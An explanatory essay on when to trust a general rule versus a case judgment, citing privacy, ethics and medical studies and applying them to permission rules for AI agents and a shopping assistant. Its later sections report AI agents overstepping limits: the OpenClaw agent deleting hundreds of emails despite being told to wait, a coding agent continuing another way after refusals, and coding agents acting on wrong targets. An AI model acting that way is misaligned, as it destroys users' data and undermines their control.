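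The experiment also involved no real money or data, so approving an action was harmless. Yan recruited 19 of the 35 rule writers later and put them all in that group instead of assigning them at random. When Yan repeated the main analysis with only the 16 randomly assigned rule writers, they blocked 25 points less overreach than people who approved each action, so the late recruits did not create the result. The analyses of examples, rules and approvals were exploratory. They describe what these participants did but can't show that writing rules caused people to approve more.

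Even a firm rule works only if software can recognise the actions it covers. Yan tested a language model that sorted 120 tools, some chosen for their ambiguity, into categories based on their descriptions. Software using these categories to enforce a "never" rule for one category would have missed 14% of the tools that belonged in that category and blocked 4% of the tools that did not. The experiment avoided this problem by fixing the categories in advance.

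### Predicting permission decisions

If people will not settle cases in advance, software might predict their decisions. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this with 205 people in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. Participants imagined training an assistant and decided which personal data it could share with tools, such as a travel booking service. For each piece of data, they could always share it, share it this time but be asked again, withhold it this time but be asked again, or never share it.

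Decisions were fairly consistent within some areas of life. For entertainment and smart-home requests, about 85% of participants either shared all the data or withheld all of it. For shopping, finance and travel, only 32% to 44% did. In finance, some participants shared their tax filing status but withheld their bank account number. This differs from retest consistency because participants judged different pieces of data, not the same ones twice.

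The researchers gave a language model some of each person's earlier decisions, background information such as age and attitude to privacy, and predictions based on people who had answered similarly. The model then correctly predicted 85.1% of that person's other decisions. Always predicting "share" would have been correct 69% of the time. The model would have shared 15% of the data that people never wanted to share, and withheld 15% of the data that they always wanted to share.

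The model's accuracy rose to 94.4% on its most confident predictions, but these covered just 26% of the decisions. Accuracy on the rest was therefore about 82%. Without any earlier decisions from the person, the model was right 66.9% of the time, slightly worse than always predicting "share". Adding the person's answers to between one and four questions raised this to 77.7%.

Wu and colleagues tested the model only on "always" and "never" answers, which mainly explains why people's decisions seem so predictable even though Yan's participants would not commit to rules. On average, participants answered "always" 34% of the time and "never" 11%, so the test left out more than half of their answers, which asked the assistant to check again. Of 100 typical decisions, the test would include only about 45, and the model would be confident about roughly 12 of them. The 85.1% figure shows that software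 can often predict a decision when a person is willing to make it permanent, but not that people are willing to do so for most requests.

The two studies also used different kinds of questions. Participants in the prediction study judged one piece of data for one tool and one purpose, while Yan's participants had to choose a single rule for all spending or all deletions. Someone could always share their music history with an entertainment app and never share their passport number. Their decisions would be easy to predict from the details, even though no single rule for "private information" would cover both.

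Some people were hard to predict even with the details. One participant was generally willing to share data about travel, health and the home but often refused for shopping, finance and social life. The model was right about this person only 49% of the time, probably because it applied the person's habits in one area to another.

Correctly predicting what a user would choose also does not always lead to a good decision. When participants wrongly believed that a tool needed a piece of data, they shared it 78% of the time. A model that learns from such decisions will repeat the mistake. Such a model might also have learned to predict the approvals in Yan's experiment, and would then have allowed the same overreach without asking.

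### What software practitioners approve

Software developers, whom Yan excluded, often handle permission requests from coding agents in their daily work. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

Their decisions depended heavily on circumstances. Nearly all (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access, and 82% were more willing when the agent worked in an isolated environment. About two-thirds were less willing when a request did not fit the task. Many also described firm limits. For instance, 62% said they would never grant access to sensitive data, and 56% said they would never grant full control of the system.

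These limits are general statements, like the "never" answers that Yan's participants gave before the task. Practitioners may keep to them more reliably because they know what the access could lead to. But the survey recruited volunteers through professional contacts and online communities and recorded what they said they would do, so it cannot show how often practitioners make exceptions.

Only 48% of practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, while 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that having to click to approve requests every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a faster tool. Even so, 22% refused to give blanket permission and preferred the agent to ask each time.

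Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. They cite a report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its permission prompts. That figure does not show whether people had thought about the requests, most of which may well have been harmless. To learn what people want, a researcher would have to ask them about some of the approved actions later, when they are not in a hurry.

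Approval can also cover more than the person intended. One interviewee asked an agent to change one project but gave it access to the whole workspace, and it changed other projects too, as its permissions allowed.

A refusal is just as hard to turn into a rule. Another interviewee refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued the work another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the earlier refusals. Someone who stops an agent from reading a password file may object only to opening that file, or to any method that needs the password. Choosing "deny" does not show which they meant, so an agent that treats the refusal as a rule has to guess how far it extends.

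## What the studies share and which judgment to trust

The table gives each gap as the share of case judgments that conflict with the rule, where a study's results allow this. The last column names the most likely of the five sources of disagreement: an unforeseen case, a poor rule language, an error in writing the rule, a change of mind, or inconsistent case judgments. These entries are inferences, because few of the studies tested one source against another.

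| Domain and study | Who wrote the rule | What counted as the case judgment | Size of the gap | Likeliest source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location sharing, laboratory (Sadeh) | Each participant | Answers to 30 to 45 imagined requests | 41% at first, 30% for the final rules | Unforeseen cases at first, then unclear |
| Location sharing, field (Sadeh) | Each user | Later verdicts on real requests | 21% | Unclear |
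| Facebook posts (Madejski and colleagues) | Each participant, or Facebook by default | Confirming that a setting was wrong | 18 violations per person, no rate | Poor rule language, apart from the defaults |
| Smart-home repairs (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues) | The researchers | None, since the researchers set the goal | No rate, but at least 38 of 50 repairs by hand fell short | Errors in writing |
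| Comment filters (Wang and colleagues) | Each participant | Labels on 100 comments, given beforehand | Similar for prompts and keyword rules, though prompts had higher recall | Unforeseen cases |
| Cutting in line (Awad and colleagues) | Nobody, since the ban is a familiar norm | Whether one act was acceptable | 21% to 89% for a flat ban, depending on the case | Unforeseen cases (unstated exceptions) |
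| Population ethics (Schoenegger and Grodeck) | The researchers, with participants endorsing it | Choices between imagined populations | No rate, only which belief people gave up | Unforeseen cases |
| Food donations (Lee and colleagues) | Each participant, after judging 40 to 50 pairs | Choices between two organisations | 22% | Change of mind and inconsistency |
| Phone permissions (Wijesekera and colleagues) | Each participant, through a first answer | Later answers about the same app and permission | 15% for the median person | Inconsistency or a poor rule language |
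| AI agents (Yan) | Each participant, in four categories | Approving or refusing each action | No rate, because most rules were "ask" | Poor rule language |

### Where the studies agree and differ

Effort alone did little to improve people's rules, but seeing cases helped more. The time PeopleFinder's users spent barely predicted how accurate their rules were, and the precision of comment filters levelled off while participants were still working on them. No study in the table shows extra time closing a gap without new information about cases. PeopleFinder's rules improved after users had judged some requests, and people grading a language model's answers added criteria once they saw kinds of bad answers they had not expected.

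Cases help because people don't readily think of exceptions when they consider a general statement. Lerner and Leslie describe experiments by Jönsson and Hampton (2006) in which people were far more willing to accept "All lambs are friendly" than "All dirty German lambs are friendly", although the second follows from the first. The calendar's owner could similarly accept "never share my calendar" but hesitate over "never share my calendar with my spouse". Thinking of the spouse unprompted takes effort. In another experiment that Lerner and Leslie cite, people thought of fewer counterexamples to a general claim while they tapped an unusual pattern with their fingers. Someone who writes rules while distracted may therefore miss more exceptions.

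The general rules erred in different directions. Facebook settings showed posts to unwanted viewers more often than they hid posts from wanted ones, while a flat ban on cutting in line can err only by forbidding cuts that people would accept. Few of the studies attached real consequences to participants' choices. PeopleFinder's field users revealed their actual location, but the phone users' answers did not affect their apps, and Yan's participants spent no real money.

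The studies also differ in whether people changed the rule or the verdict. Most people who resolved a conflict in population ethics gave up the principle, but the food charity volunteer who decided that size should not matter tried to make her later verdicts fit her rule. Most of the other studies could not have detected a change like hers, because they used people's verdicts as the correct answers when scoring the rules. If a rule matches 78% of a person's verdicts, the other 22% count as the rule's failures under this method, even if the person would side with the rule in half of those cases after thinking about them.

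### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

The phone users' first answers matched about 85% of their later ones, while the food charity's scoring rules matched 78% of their authors' choices. However, the phone users' answers were easier to predict. Refusing every request would have matched 75% of them, whereas guessing between two organisations would have matched only 50% of the choices. The first answers therefore gained 9.6 of the 25 points available above the simplest alternative (38%), and the scoring rules gained 28 of 50 (56%).

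Noise in people's answers could reverse the order again. If inconsistent answers limited even a perfect phone rule to 90%, the first answers would have gained 9.6 of 15 possible points, or 64%. That would put them ahead of the scoring rules, provided the charity's participants always answered consistently. Neither study asked people about the same case twice, so nobody knows how large the corrections for noise should be.

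The choice of cases matters just as much. A researcher could get almost any failure rate between 21% and 89% for the ban on cutting in line by changing how many customers want a sandwich and how many urgently need sugar. Other entries in the table measure something different, such as the number of Facebook violations rather than a share of verdicts.

### The case for the case judgment

People judging a case know who is asking and why, which they had to guess when they wrote the rule. Physicians make this point about clinical guidelines in *The physician's experience of changing clinical practice*. One followed a guideline against routine liver tests for people taking statins, which lower cholesterol, but kept testing patients with chronic liver disease. The physician called this individualising the guideline, but by their own account the guideline covered only people with healthy livers.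 So even someone who intends to follow a rule needs to know enough about the case to tell whether the rule applies.

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy makes a stronger claim. As a moral particularist, he denies that morality depends on general principles. In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) he argues that a fact can be a reason for an action in one case and no reason, or even a reason against it, in another. Having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it to the lender, but Dancy thinks the borrower has no reason at all to do so if the lender stole it from a library. On this view, better foresight would not be enough to produce a complete rule, because what counts as a reason depends on the rest of the situation.

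A defender of rules can add the missing condition, so that the rule becomes "return what you borrow unless the lender had no right to it." Dancy can answer that the new condition will have exceptions too, perhaps without end. He may be right, but most people only need a rule that is right more often than they would be if they decided each time. Particularism doesn't address how often people judge cases correctly, and someone can agree with Dancy that reasons vary from case to case but still be bad at recognising them when tired.

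Peter Singer objects more directly. Lerner and Leslie report his suggestion that our judgments about particular cases may all come from discarded religious systems, warped views of sex, or customs that once helped a group survive. If so, a principle that contradicts them might be an improvement. But this is a reason to investigate where a judgment came from, and it has little force against many everyday judgments, such as wanting your spouse to see your calendar, that can be explained without a discarded religion.

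A judgment about one case can also count against a rule without refuting it. Lerner and Leslie point out that people still believe that ravens are black although some are albino, but stopped believing that swans are white after finding many black swans in Australia. Sharing a calendar with a spouse may be an exception like the albino ravens, one that leaves the owner's general wish for privacy intact. If the owner also wants to share it with siblings, neighbours and most colleagues, those cases are more like the black swans, and "I keep my calendar private" no longer describes what the owner wants.

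### The case for the rule

Schauer's book *Playing by the Rules* (1991) defends rules as a way of limiting bad decisions. Following a rule gives the wrong result in some cases that a good judge would have got right, but it prevents errors that a poor judge would have made. The same person can be in a better state to decide when writing a rule than when later wanting to break it.

Suppose a rule gives the wrong result in 10% of cases. Its author, deciding case by case, is wrong 5% of the time when rested and 20% of the time when tired or under pressure. If a share t of the decisions come at bad moments, the author's overall error rate is

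5% + 15% × t,

which exceeds 10% once t is above one-third. The best policy would be to follow the rule when tired and decide freely when rested, but it works only if people can tell which state they are in.

Doctors faced this kind of pressure early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Physicians' Acceptance of Triage Guidelines in the Context of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a physician who had to decide instantly whether to intubate patients reported feeling protected by the guidelines. Another valued knowing that a limit was not just a personal decision. Three participants saw the guidelines as a source of direction and protection, but four wanted only a general framework that they could interpret. These accounts don't show whether the guidelines improved the doctors' decisions.

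Rules can also prevent favouritism. *Conscientious Non-objection in Intensive Care* notes that a patient's access to intensive care can depend on which physician is on duty, often without the family knowing, and calls such variation arbitrary and unjust. A shared rule would reduce it. But rules also treat unlike cases alike, as the restaurant's ban on dogs does.

People can also make their judgments more consistent by comparing cases. *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered* (Paulo, 2019) discusses a wartime example from the philosopher Richmond Campbell. A Norwegian family was sheltering Jan Baalsrud, a resistance fighter the Nazis were hunting. The mother reluctantly decided they had to surrender him, because the Nazis would kill the family if they found him. Her son Marius then asked what she would want another family to do if he were in Jan's place. She could find no morally relevant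 difference between the two cases, and the family decided to help Jan.

The comparison exposed a kind of favouritism without anyone stating a rule, but only because Marius thought of the second case. Two doctors on different shifts may each be consistent and still treat similar patients differently. A shared rule could prevent this.

Other people also need to know what to expect. Paulo quotes Campbell and his co-author Victor Kumar, who argue that someone who didn't care about consistency would become unpredictable and lose credibility. If a manager never schedules meetings on Fridays, the staff can arrange childcare or travel for that day. One useful Friday meeting may do them little harm, but if they can no longer rely on the rule, they lose most of its value. A manager who judges only whether this meeting would be useful will overlook that loss.

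### Rules as commitments

The psychiatrist George Ainslie, in *Breakdown of Will* (2001), explains how a personal rule can help people resist temptation. Ainslie argues that people discount delayed rewards steeply at first and then more gradually, roughly according to

present value = size of reward ÷ (1 + k × delay).

Suppose that k is 1 per day. Checking work email late at night gives someone an immediate reward of 6, and leaving it alone gives a reward of 10 the next day, in the form of better sleep. Tonight the second reward is worth only 10 ÷ 2 = 5, so they check. But suppose they expect tonight's choice to set a precedent for a whole week. The seven rewards for checking are now worth 15.6 in total and the seven for abstaining are worth 17.2, so they leave the email alone. A rule against late email ties the nights together in this way. (If rewards lost a fixed percentage of their value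 each day, adding more nights would not change which total was larger.)

On this account, wanting to check "just tonight" is not evidence that the rule is wrong. The person expected to feel that way and adopted the rule because of it. An exception can also do harm beyond that night, since it weakens the expectation that the person will keep to the rule on later nights.

Ainslie also notes that people can become so concerned with keeping such a rule that they miss what is good about the present situation, and that they can persuade themselves a lapse was an exception. Someone who refuses to check their email when a relative is in hospital has kept their rule but neglected something more important. Many rules are also not commitments. The calendar's owner was not trying to resist a temptation to tell their spouse about Thursday, so keeping the rule has no such benefit.

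### One patient or many

Sometimes neither the general judgment nor the case-by-case one is clearly wrong. In an experiment that Donald Redelmeier and the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1990, physicians considered either an individual patient or a group of similar patients. Those who considered an individual were more likely to order additional tests and less likely to ask about organ donation, according to *Bias in the ER* (Nautilus, 2017), an excerpt from a book by Michael Lewis.

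Both answers about testing can seem reasonable. Imagine a test that takes 20 minutes and helps one patient in 200. For the patient in the room, 20 minutes is little time to spend for a chance of avoiding harm. For 200 patients, the same test takes about 67 hours and helps one person. The time spent per patient helped is the same in both descriptions, but the first draws attention to a patient who might be helped, and the second to everything else staff could do in 67 hours.

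Redelmeier and Tversky argued that a conflict between a patient's interests and society's does not fully explain the discrepancy, which they wrote "exists in the mind of the physician". They thought it odd to endorse a treatment in every case but reject it in general. A doctor who orders the test for each patient has adopted a policy of testing everyone, whether or not they would approve it. The experiment does not show which answer the doctor should change. It also does not show that any one physician held contradictory views, because different physicians considered the individual and the group.

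Many people refuse a single bet with an equal chance of winning $150 or losing $100 but accept 100 such bets, which together carry only about a 2% chance of losing money. *On the Framing of Multiple Prospects* (1992) grew out of this puzzle and reports that people tend to judge a gamble by itself when it is singled out from a larger set. Redelmeier and Tversky regard this as a violation of the standard theory of rational choice.

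The comparison with medicine is imperfect because winnings from one bet can cover losses from another, but one patient's recovery does not compensate another patient for being harmed. A doctor may have a moral reason for refusing to add up outcomes across patients, but that doctor should then give the same answer for the group as for the individual.

Later evidence has weakened part of the original finding. In *Further Explorations of Medical Decisions for Individuals and for Groups*, Dekay, Nickerson and colleagues (2000) asked 1,013 prospective jurors about one of the original scenarios, a risky treatment for an incurable blood condition. How strongly the jurors recommended the treatment did not differ significantly between one patient and a group. When the researchers reworded the response options and counted only whether people recommended the treatment, they were more likely to do so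 for the group, the opposite of the earlier result. The researchers conclude that such differences are not robust. They did not retest the physicians' decisions about extra tests or organ donation, so those conflicts may still be real.

### Preferences that depend on the question

Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, argues that people often construct their preferences while answering. If so, they may have had no earlier preference that could show which judgment to trust. In one study, participants considered two bets, an 8/9 chance of winning $4 and a 1/9 chance of winning $40. When asked to choose one, 71% chose the likely small prize, but 67% put a higher price on the unlikely large prize when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. At least 38% must therefore have chosen the small prize but priced the large one higher.

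Tversky argues that these reversals happen because naming a price in dollars makes people give more weight to the dollar prize. The reversals fell by nearly half when the prizes were things like cinema passes or restaurant dinners. Something similar may have happened to the food charity staff member whose scoring rule favoured poor areas but whose choices gave more weight to travel time.

If so, neither her rule nor her choices necessarily reveal a preference she already had. She still has to decide which to act on, and she can consider which she would defend after seeing both. Her answer would then be a decision about what to value, which she could not have learned from more testing.

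### When each deserves more trust

When a case seems to call for an exception to a rule, it helps to ask whether the person who made the rule foresaw that kind of case. Suppose someone decides not to shop online after midnight because they usually regret those purchases. Wanting a jacket at 1 am gives them no new reason to buy it, since they made the rule for moments like this. Needing medicine for a sick child at that hour is a better reason for an exception, because they weren't thinking of medicine when they made the rule and refusing to buy it wouldn't prevent regret.

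A case judgment deserves more trust if the person would repeat it the next day and apply it to someone they dislike. It also deserves more trust when other cases support it. The rule deserves more trust when the person is in a hurry, when someone who benefits from an exception is pressing for it, or when other people have made plans around the rule. The same is true when each exception does little harm but there will be many of them, because a person looking at one case at a time may never notice the total.

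These conditions can conflict. The owner might get an urgent message, apparently from a spouse who is stranded at an airport and needs a password. The message gives the owner new facts but also puts the owner under pressure. The new facts are a reason to make an exception, but the pressure is a reason to distrust the judgment that one is justified. How much harm each mistake would do then matters more than any general preference for rules or case-by-case judgments. Waiting ten minutes to call the spouse may be inconvenient, but the owner cannot take back a password once a stranger has it.

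## Writing standing instructions for an AI assistant

No study has tested a complete procedure for writing standing instructions, but the research on rules and case judgments suggests one. The user judges some real cases, drafts a rule that fits them, tests it on other cases, revises it and keeps checking the results. Suppose Ana has an AI assistant that can order things online, and she is about to tell it, "Buy anything under $30 without asking me."

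### Judging cases before writing the rule

Ana collects 100 small purchases from her order history and card statements. They are all things she decided to buy, so she replaces some with offers she turned down, such as delivery insurance and free trials. She sets aside 60 at random without judging them. For each of the other 40, she decides whether she would have been happy for the assistant to buy it without asking her.

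She does this first so that the rule can't influence her answers, as happened to the food charity volunteer who decided that size should not matter.

Ana would refuse nine of the 40: four optional extras, three free trials that turn into paid subscriptions, and two gifts she would rather choose herself. A week later she judges the ten hardest cases again. If her answers about some kind of purchase keep changing, she may want the assistant to ask her first.

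### Drafting the rule with its purpose

Ana then writes this draft:

> Save me time on routine orders without spending money on things I didn't choose. Buy items I have asked for or bought before, up to $30 including delivery. Never add optional extras, start a subscription or buy a gift.

The first sentence gives the purpose, which can help with cases the exceptions don't cover. If a shop suggests a $2 donation at checkout, the assistant can infer that Ana would decline. But the purpose can also give the assistant a reason to override the rule, since a $34 order of her usual coffee would save her time too. People weigh both the wording and the purpose of a rule, and the assistant can't tell which matters more to Ana here, so she adds that the $30 limit always applies.

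Vague references are another danger. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews 22 agent systems and notes that agents must follow users' rules reliably even when the conditions are ambiguous. Coding agents often do badly at this. For *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches of a project, with approval prompts switched off. They worded each task in 32 ways, varying how clearly the instruction stated the action, how precisely it identified the target, and whether a mistake would affect a shared system.

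When the agents acted, they affected the wrong object or went further than necessary in 56% to 68% of runs, depending on the agent and model. Unclear targets caused most of the wrong-object errors. Wording that placed the task on a shared or live system barely reduced how often the agents acted.

Ji and colleagues made most of the wordings vague on purpose, so their percentages don't predict how often a shopping assistant would fail. The pattern may still apply to one. If Ana's history contains two kinds of coffee, naming the one she wants will probably help more than telling the assistant to be careful with her money.

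### Testing the draft on unseen cases

Ana now judges the 60 purchases she set aside. Then she has the assistant apply her draft instructions to the same purchases, with its ability to buy turned off. If she applied the draft herself, she might fill in what she meant without noticing that she had left it out.

| | Rule allows | Rule stops |
|---|---|---|
| Ana would accept | 46 | 4 (wrong blocks) |
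| Ana would refuse | 4 (wrong allows) | 6 |

The draft matches 52 of her 60 judgments (87%), slightly more than the 50 (83%) that her original idea of buying anything under $30 would have matched. The bigger improvement is that it wrongly allows four purchases instead of ten.

To compare the two kinds of error, Ana counts the nuisance of answering one prompt as 1 point. She gives a bad purchase 20 points, because she has to notice it and return it, and a wrong block 2, because she has to place the order herself. Over these 60 cases, the original rule would have totaled 200 points, and the draft totals 88 (4 × 20 + 4 × 2).

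### Choosing between allow and ask

The draft lets the assistant make 50 of the purchases, and Ana would refuse four of them, or 8%. She could keep allowing such purchases or have the assistant ask about each one. With p for the share of bad purchases, L for the cost of each, and a for the share of bad purchases that she approves anyway when asked, the average costs per purchase are

allow = p × L = 0.08 × 20 = 1.6

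ask = 1 + a × p × L.

If Ana catches every bad purchase, asking costs only 1 unit, the cost of the prompt. If she approves two-thirds of them, asking costs about 2.1 units, which is more than allowing everything. Two-thirds is roughly the share of overreach that people approved under ask rules in Yan's simulation. Ana might be more careful with real money, but an agent could word its requests in ways that encourage approval, a risk Feng and colleagues raise.

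Asking is worthwhile only if the losses it prevents exceed the cost of the prompt:

(1 − a) × p × L > 1.

Given her numbers, Ana would have to refuse at least five in eight of the bad purchases. If the assistant never bought anything, she would lose about 1.8 units per purchase, since she would have to place the 46 good orders herself. That is worse than allowing but better than asking carelessly.

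An approval may also be a real change of mind. Ana might reject a $12 travel insurance policy in general, then decide she wants it when she sees the offer for a particular trip. Counting that approval as a 20-unit mistake would be wrong. The table shows how the results change if Ana has really changed her mind in some of the cases where she approves a purchase she would earlier have refused.

| Approvals that are real changes of mind | Allow | Ask |
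|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Half | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| All | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The harm from allowing and the harm from asking fall by the same amount, because a purchase Ana wants does no harm whether or not the assistant asks first. Allowing therefore remains less harmful in every row. The choice depends only on how many bad purchases she would stop, not on her reasons for approving the others. This assumes she cares only about the purchase. If she would resent the assistant buying even insurance she wants without asking, then asking has an additional benefit.

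Ana can have the assistant ask only about the kinds of purchases she refuses most often, where an ask rule does the most good. Suppose eight of the 50 purchases came from sellers she had never used, and those eight included three of the four bad ones. Asking about only those eight adds 8 units to her losses. If she approves two of the three bad purchases anyway, they add another 40, and the one bad purchase from a familiar seller adds 20. Her total loss is 68 units, or about 1.4 per purchase, which is less than if the assistant allowed everything or asked about everything.

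### How much a perfect test proves

Ana adds "Ask me before buying from a seller I haven't used." She chose this revision to fit the last 60 cases, so she needs new ones to test it. Over the next few months she judges another 50 purchases, and each judgment matches the rule.

A rule that makes no errors in 50 independent cases could still have an error rate of up to about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the true error rate is e, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − e)ⁿ. With 50 cases, that chance falls to 5% when e is about 5.8%. Statisticians approximate this upper limit as 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

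At an error rate of 6%, Ana would lose an average of 1.2 units per purchase if all the errors were bad purchases, which is more than she loses to a prompt. Prompts become worthwhile at a rate of 5% if she catches every bad purchase. She would need about 60 cases without an error to rule out a rate above 5%, and about 300 to rule out a rate above 1%.

If she wants to know what share of the assistant's purchases are bad, only purchases that the rule allowed count towards n. If the rule allowed 40 of the 50, the limit is 7.5%. The calculation also assumes that future purchases will resemble the ones she tested, so she would learn little about concert ticket purchases from 50 successful grocery orders.

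### Reviewing a log

After Ana starts using the rule, she reads a random sample of the assistant's decisions each month. The log has to include purchases the assistant declined to make, or she will never see the ones it was wrong to block. It should also include purchases she approved. If she judges those again before seeing her earlier answers, she will learn how often she approves things she later regrets, and can replace the borrowed figure of two-thirds with her own.

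A disagreement in the log doesn't always need a new rule. When Ana orders a gift through the assistant because she is ill, she can mark the order as a one-off, as families could with the thermostat's "boost" button.

### Which steps researchers have tested

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Judge cases before writing the rule | Inference. The food charity's participants did this, but nobody compared it with writing the rule first |
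| State the purpose and known exceptions | Inference from how people interpret rules and make exceptions |
| Test on unseen cases and count both errors | Researchers measure rules this way, but have not tested whether doing so helps people write better ones |
| Revise the rule | Partly tested. Location-sharing rules improved after revision, while comment filters gained recall but not precision |
| Choose between allow and ask | Arithmetic, with an approval rate from one simulation |
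| Review a log | Partly tested. Location-sharing rules did better in field trials that included a log, but the trials had no comparison group without one |

The procedure also takes work. Ana judged 150 purchases, and if each took as much effort as answering a prompt, she used 150 units of effort. Her final rule saves about 0.7 units per purchase compared with having the assistant ask about everything, so it makes up for that effort after roughly 210 purchases, or two years for someone who shops online twice a week. The full procedure therefore makes sense only for decisions that come up often or can do serious harm, unless the assistant can take over some of the work.

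### Questions, inferred principles and precedents

An assistant can interview a person instead of waiting for them to think of every exception. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. A language model asked people open questions or invented borderline cases for them to judge, on subjects such as which articles they wanted to read and when stealing a loaf of bread is acceptable. The answers were often more informative than instructions people wrote or examples they labelled. Participants also reported less effort, and the questions brought up considerations they had not thought of. A model might ask Ana whether "bought before" includes a different brand when her usual one is sold out.

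Not every question deserves an answer. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question as

expected benefit of the best action after the answer − expected benefit of the best action now.

Without asking Ana, the assistant would allow the purchase, at an expected loss of 1.6 units. A reliable answer from her would remove that loss, so it is worth 1.6 units. If she approves two-thirds of bad purchases, her answer is worth only about 0.5 units, too little to justify the prompt. A question asked while she is writing the rule can be worth far more, because the answer applies to every later purchase. She might reasonably spend two minutes explaining what she thinks of unfamiliar sellers, but not two minutes on each order.

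In October 2026 Pranav M R and colleagues reported that a small language model can learn to ask better questions. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid some of the details, and had the model question a simulated user who knew the full description. The model earned a reward for each hidden detail that appeared in its final description. When it could ask one question per hidden detail, it recovered 28% of them before training and 78% after. Training did not improve its results when it could ask no questions, so the gain came from better questions rather than better guesses.

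The researchers then tested it with 76 people, who each tried to recreate six photographs by describing them to the original or the trained model. People could stop answering questions at any point, and they answered an average of 2.81 with the trained model and 4.90 with the original. Each round also took about 94 seconds less with the trained model. Their images became more similar to the photographs by 0.016 on a scale with a maximum of 1, compared with 0.0085 for the original model.

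However, the questions were about 21 words longer, and people read and wrote more text overall. They also had the photograph in front of them throughout. Ana has no fixed target like that to check against, and a question might change what she wants. In the simulated tests, when the model could decide when to stop, it usually asked too few questions and recovered fewer details.

Software can also infer a rule from Ana's verdicts. *Inverse Constitutional AI*, by Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), starts with pairs of texts and a record of which text in each pair people preferred. A language model proposes principles that might explain the choices, and the software keeps the principles that best help a model reproduce those choices. The principles helped most when people's choices differed from what the model would otherwise have assumed.

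Several principles can fit the same choices, though. "Refuse anything a shop offers at checkout" and "refuse anything I didn't ask for" both explain why Ana refused the optional extras. But only the second would stop the assistant from ordering her usual coffee early because it found a discount. Ana should judge that case before accepting either principle.

Another option is to keep the verdicts themselves as precedents. In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023) had people and language models decide new cases by consulting either a group's past decisions or its written guidelines. For four of the five groups, decisions based on precedents matched the group's own judgments significantly more often. Ana could attach a dozen verdicts to her instruction, which would help the assistant with distinctions she can't put into words. The assistant would still have to decide which precedent a new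 purchase resembles most, and any careless verdicts would mislead it until she removed them.

### Allow, ask and deny rules in current products

Coding agents have the most developed rule systems. Their rules offer the same three choices, but for commands and tools instead of purchases. According to Anthropic, an allow rule in Claude Code lets the agent use a tool without approval, an ask rule requires confirmation, and a deny rule prevents the action. In OpenAI's *Rules*, the equivalent settings for its Codex agent are "allow", "prompt" and "forbidden".

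When two rules cover the same action, the products choose between them differently. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. Codex applies the strictest matching rule, which has the same effect. Docker's agent checks allow rules before ask rules. Gemini CLI applies the matching rule with the highest priority, according to Google's *Policy engine*.

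Suppose Ana could give each of these agents two rules, "allow purchases under $30" and "ask about sellers I haven't used". The table shows what would happen to a $20 order from a new seller.

| Product | Order of precedence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Deny, ask, allow | Asks |
| Codex | Strictest rule | Asks |
| Docker's agent | Deny, allow, ask | Buys |
| Gemini CLI | Highest priority | Depends on the priorities Ana set |

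A rule can therefore fail even when its author words it correctly and the software enforces it. Exceptions can fail too, because a narrow allow rule in Claude Code can't override a broad deny rule. "Never start a subscription" would block even the newspaper subscription that Ana has specifically allowed, so she would have to narrow the deny rule or change it to an ask rule.

Codex has features that resemble parts of Ana's procedure. A rule's author can record the reason for it and list examples of commands it should and should not cover. Codex checks these examples when it loads the rule, and a separate command shows how the rules would treat a new case. These checks can catch mistakes in how a rule is written, but they can't show whether the author would want the result, because the author supplies the expected answers.

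Both products can also turn a single approval into a rule. Claude Code's prompts often include a "don't ask again" option, but only when the prompt can display everything the new rule would allow. OpenAI advises users to review the rules that Codex suggests before accepting them. These approvals are safer than the phone's "ask on first use" because people can see what their answer will cover. Claude Code also lets people explain a refusal to the model. For example, a developer who refuses to let the agent open a password file can add that it shouldn't get the password any other way.

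Many developers nevertheless choose broad permissions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell command can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. Yan's participants mostly chose to be asked, but they supervised only 18 actions, a number developers may face in a few minutes.

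Auto mode is meant as a middle course. A separate model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or outside the user's own systems. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, deny rules and explicit ask rules still take effect first, but the software ignores allow rules broad enough to let any code run. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 research systems and five commercial agents, criticizes the commercial agents for tending to offer AI review as the only alternative to constant requests, and for not always letting users control the review.

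### When the assistant ignores a correct rule

All of this assumes that the assistant follows the rule. Summer Yue, the safety researcher in Yan's account, directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab and in February 2026 described an agent that did not. Yue had asked the agent, OpenClaw, to suggest which emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", but it deleted hundreds of messages. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue could not stop it by phone and had to run to the computer it was operating on.

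Rewording the instruction would probably have made no difference. By Yue's account, the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent replaces earlier parts of a long conversation with a summary to make room, and the summary left out the instruction. Yue had also tried to remove every instruction telling the agent to be proactive but was not sure of having found them all, so a remaining one may also have contributed.

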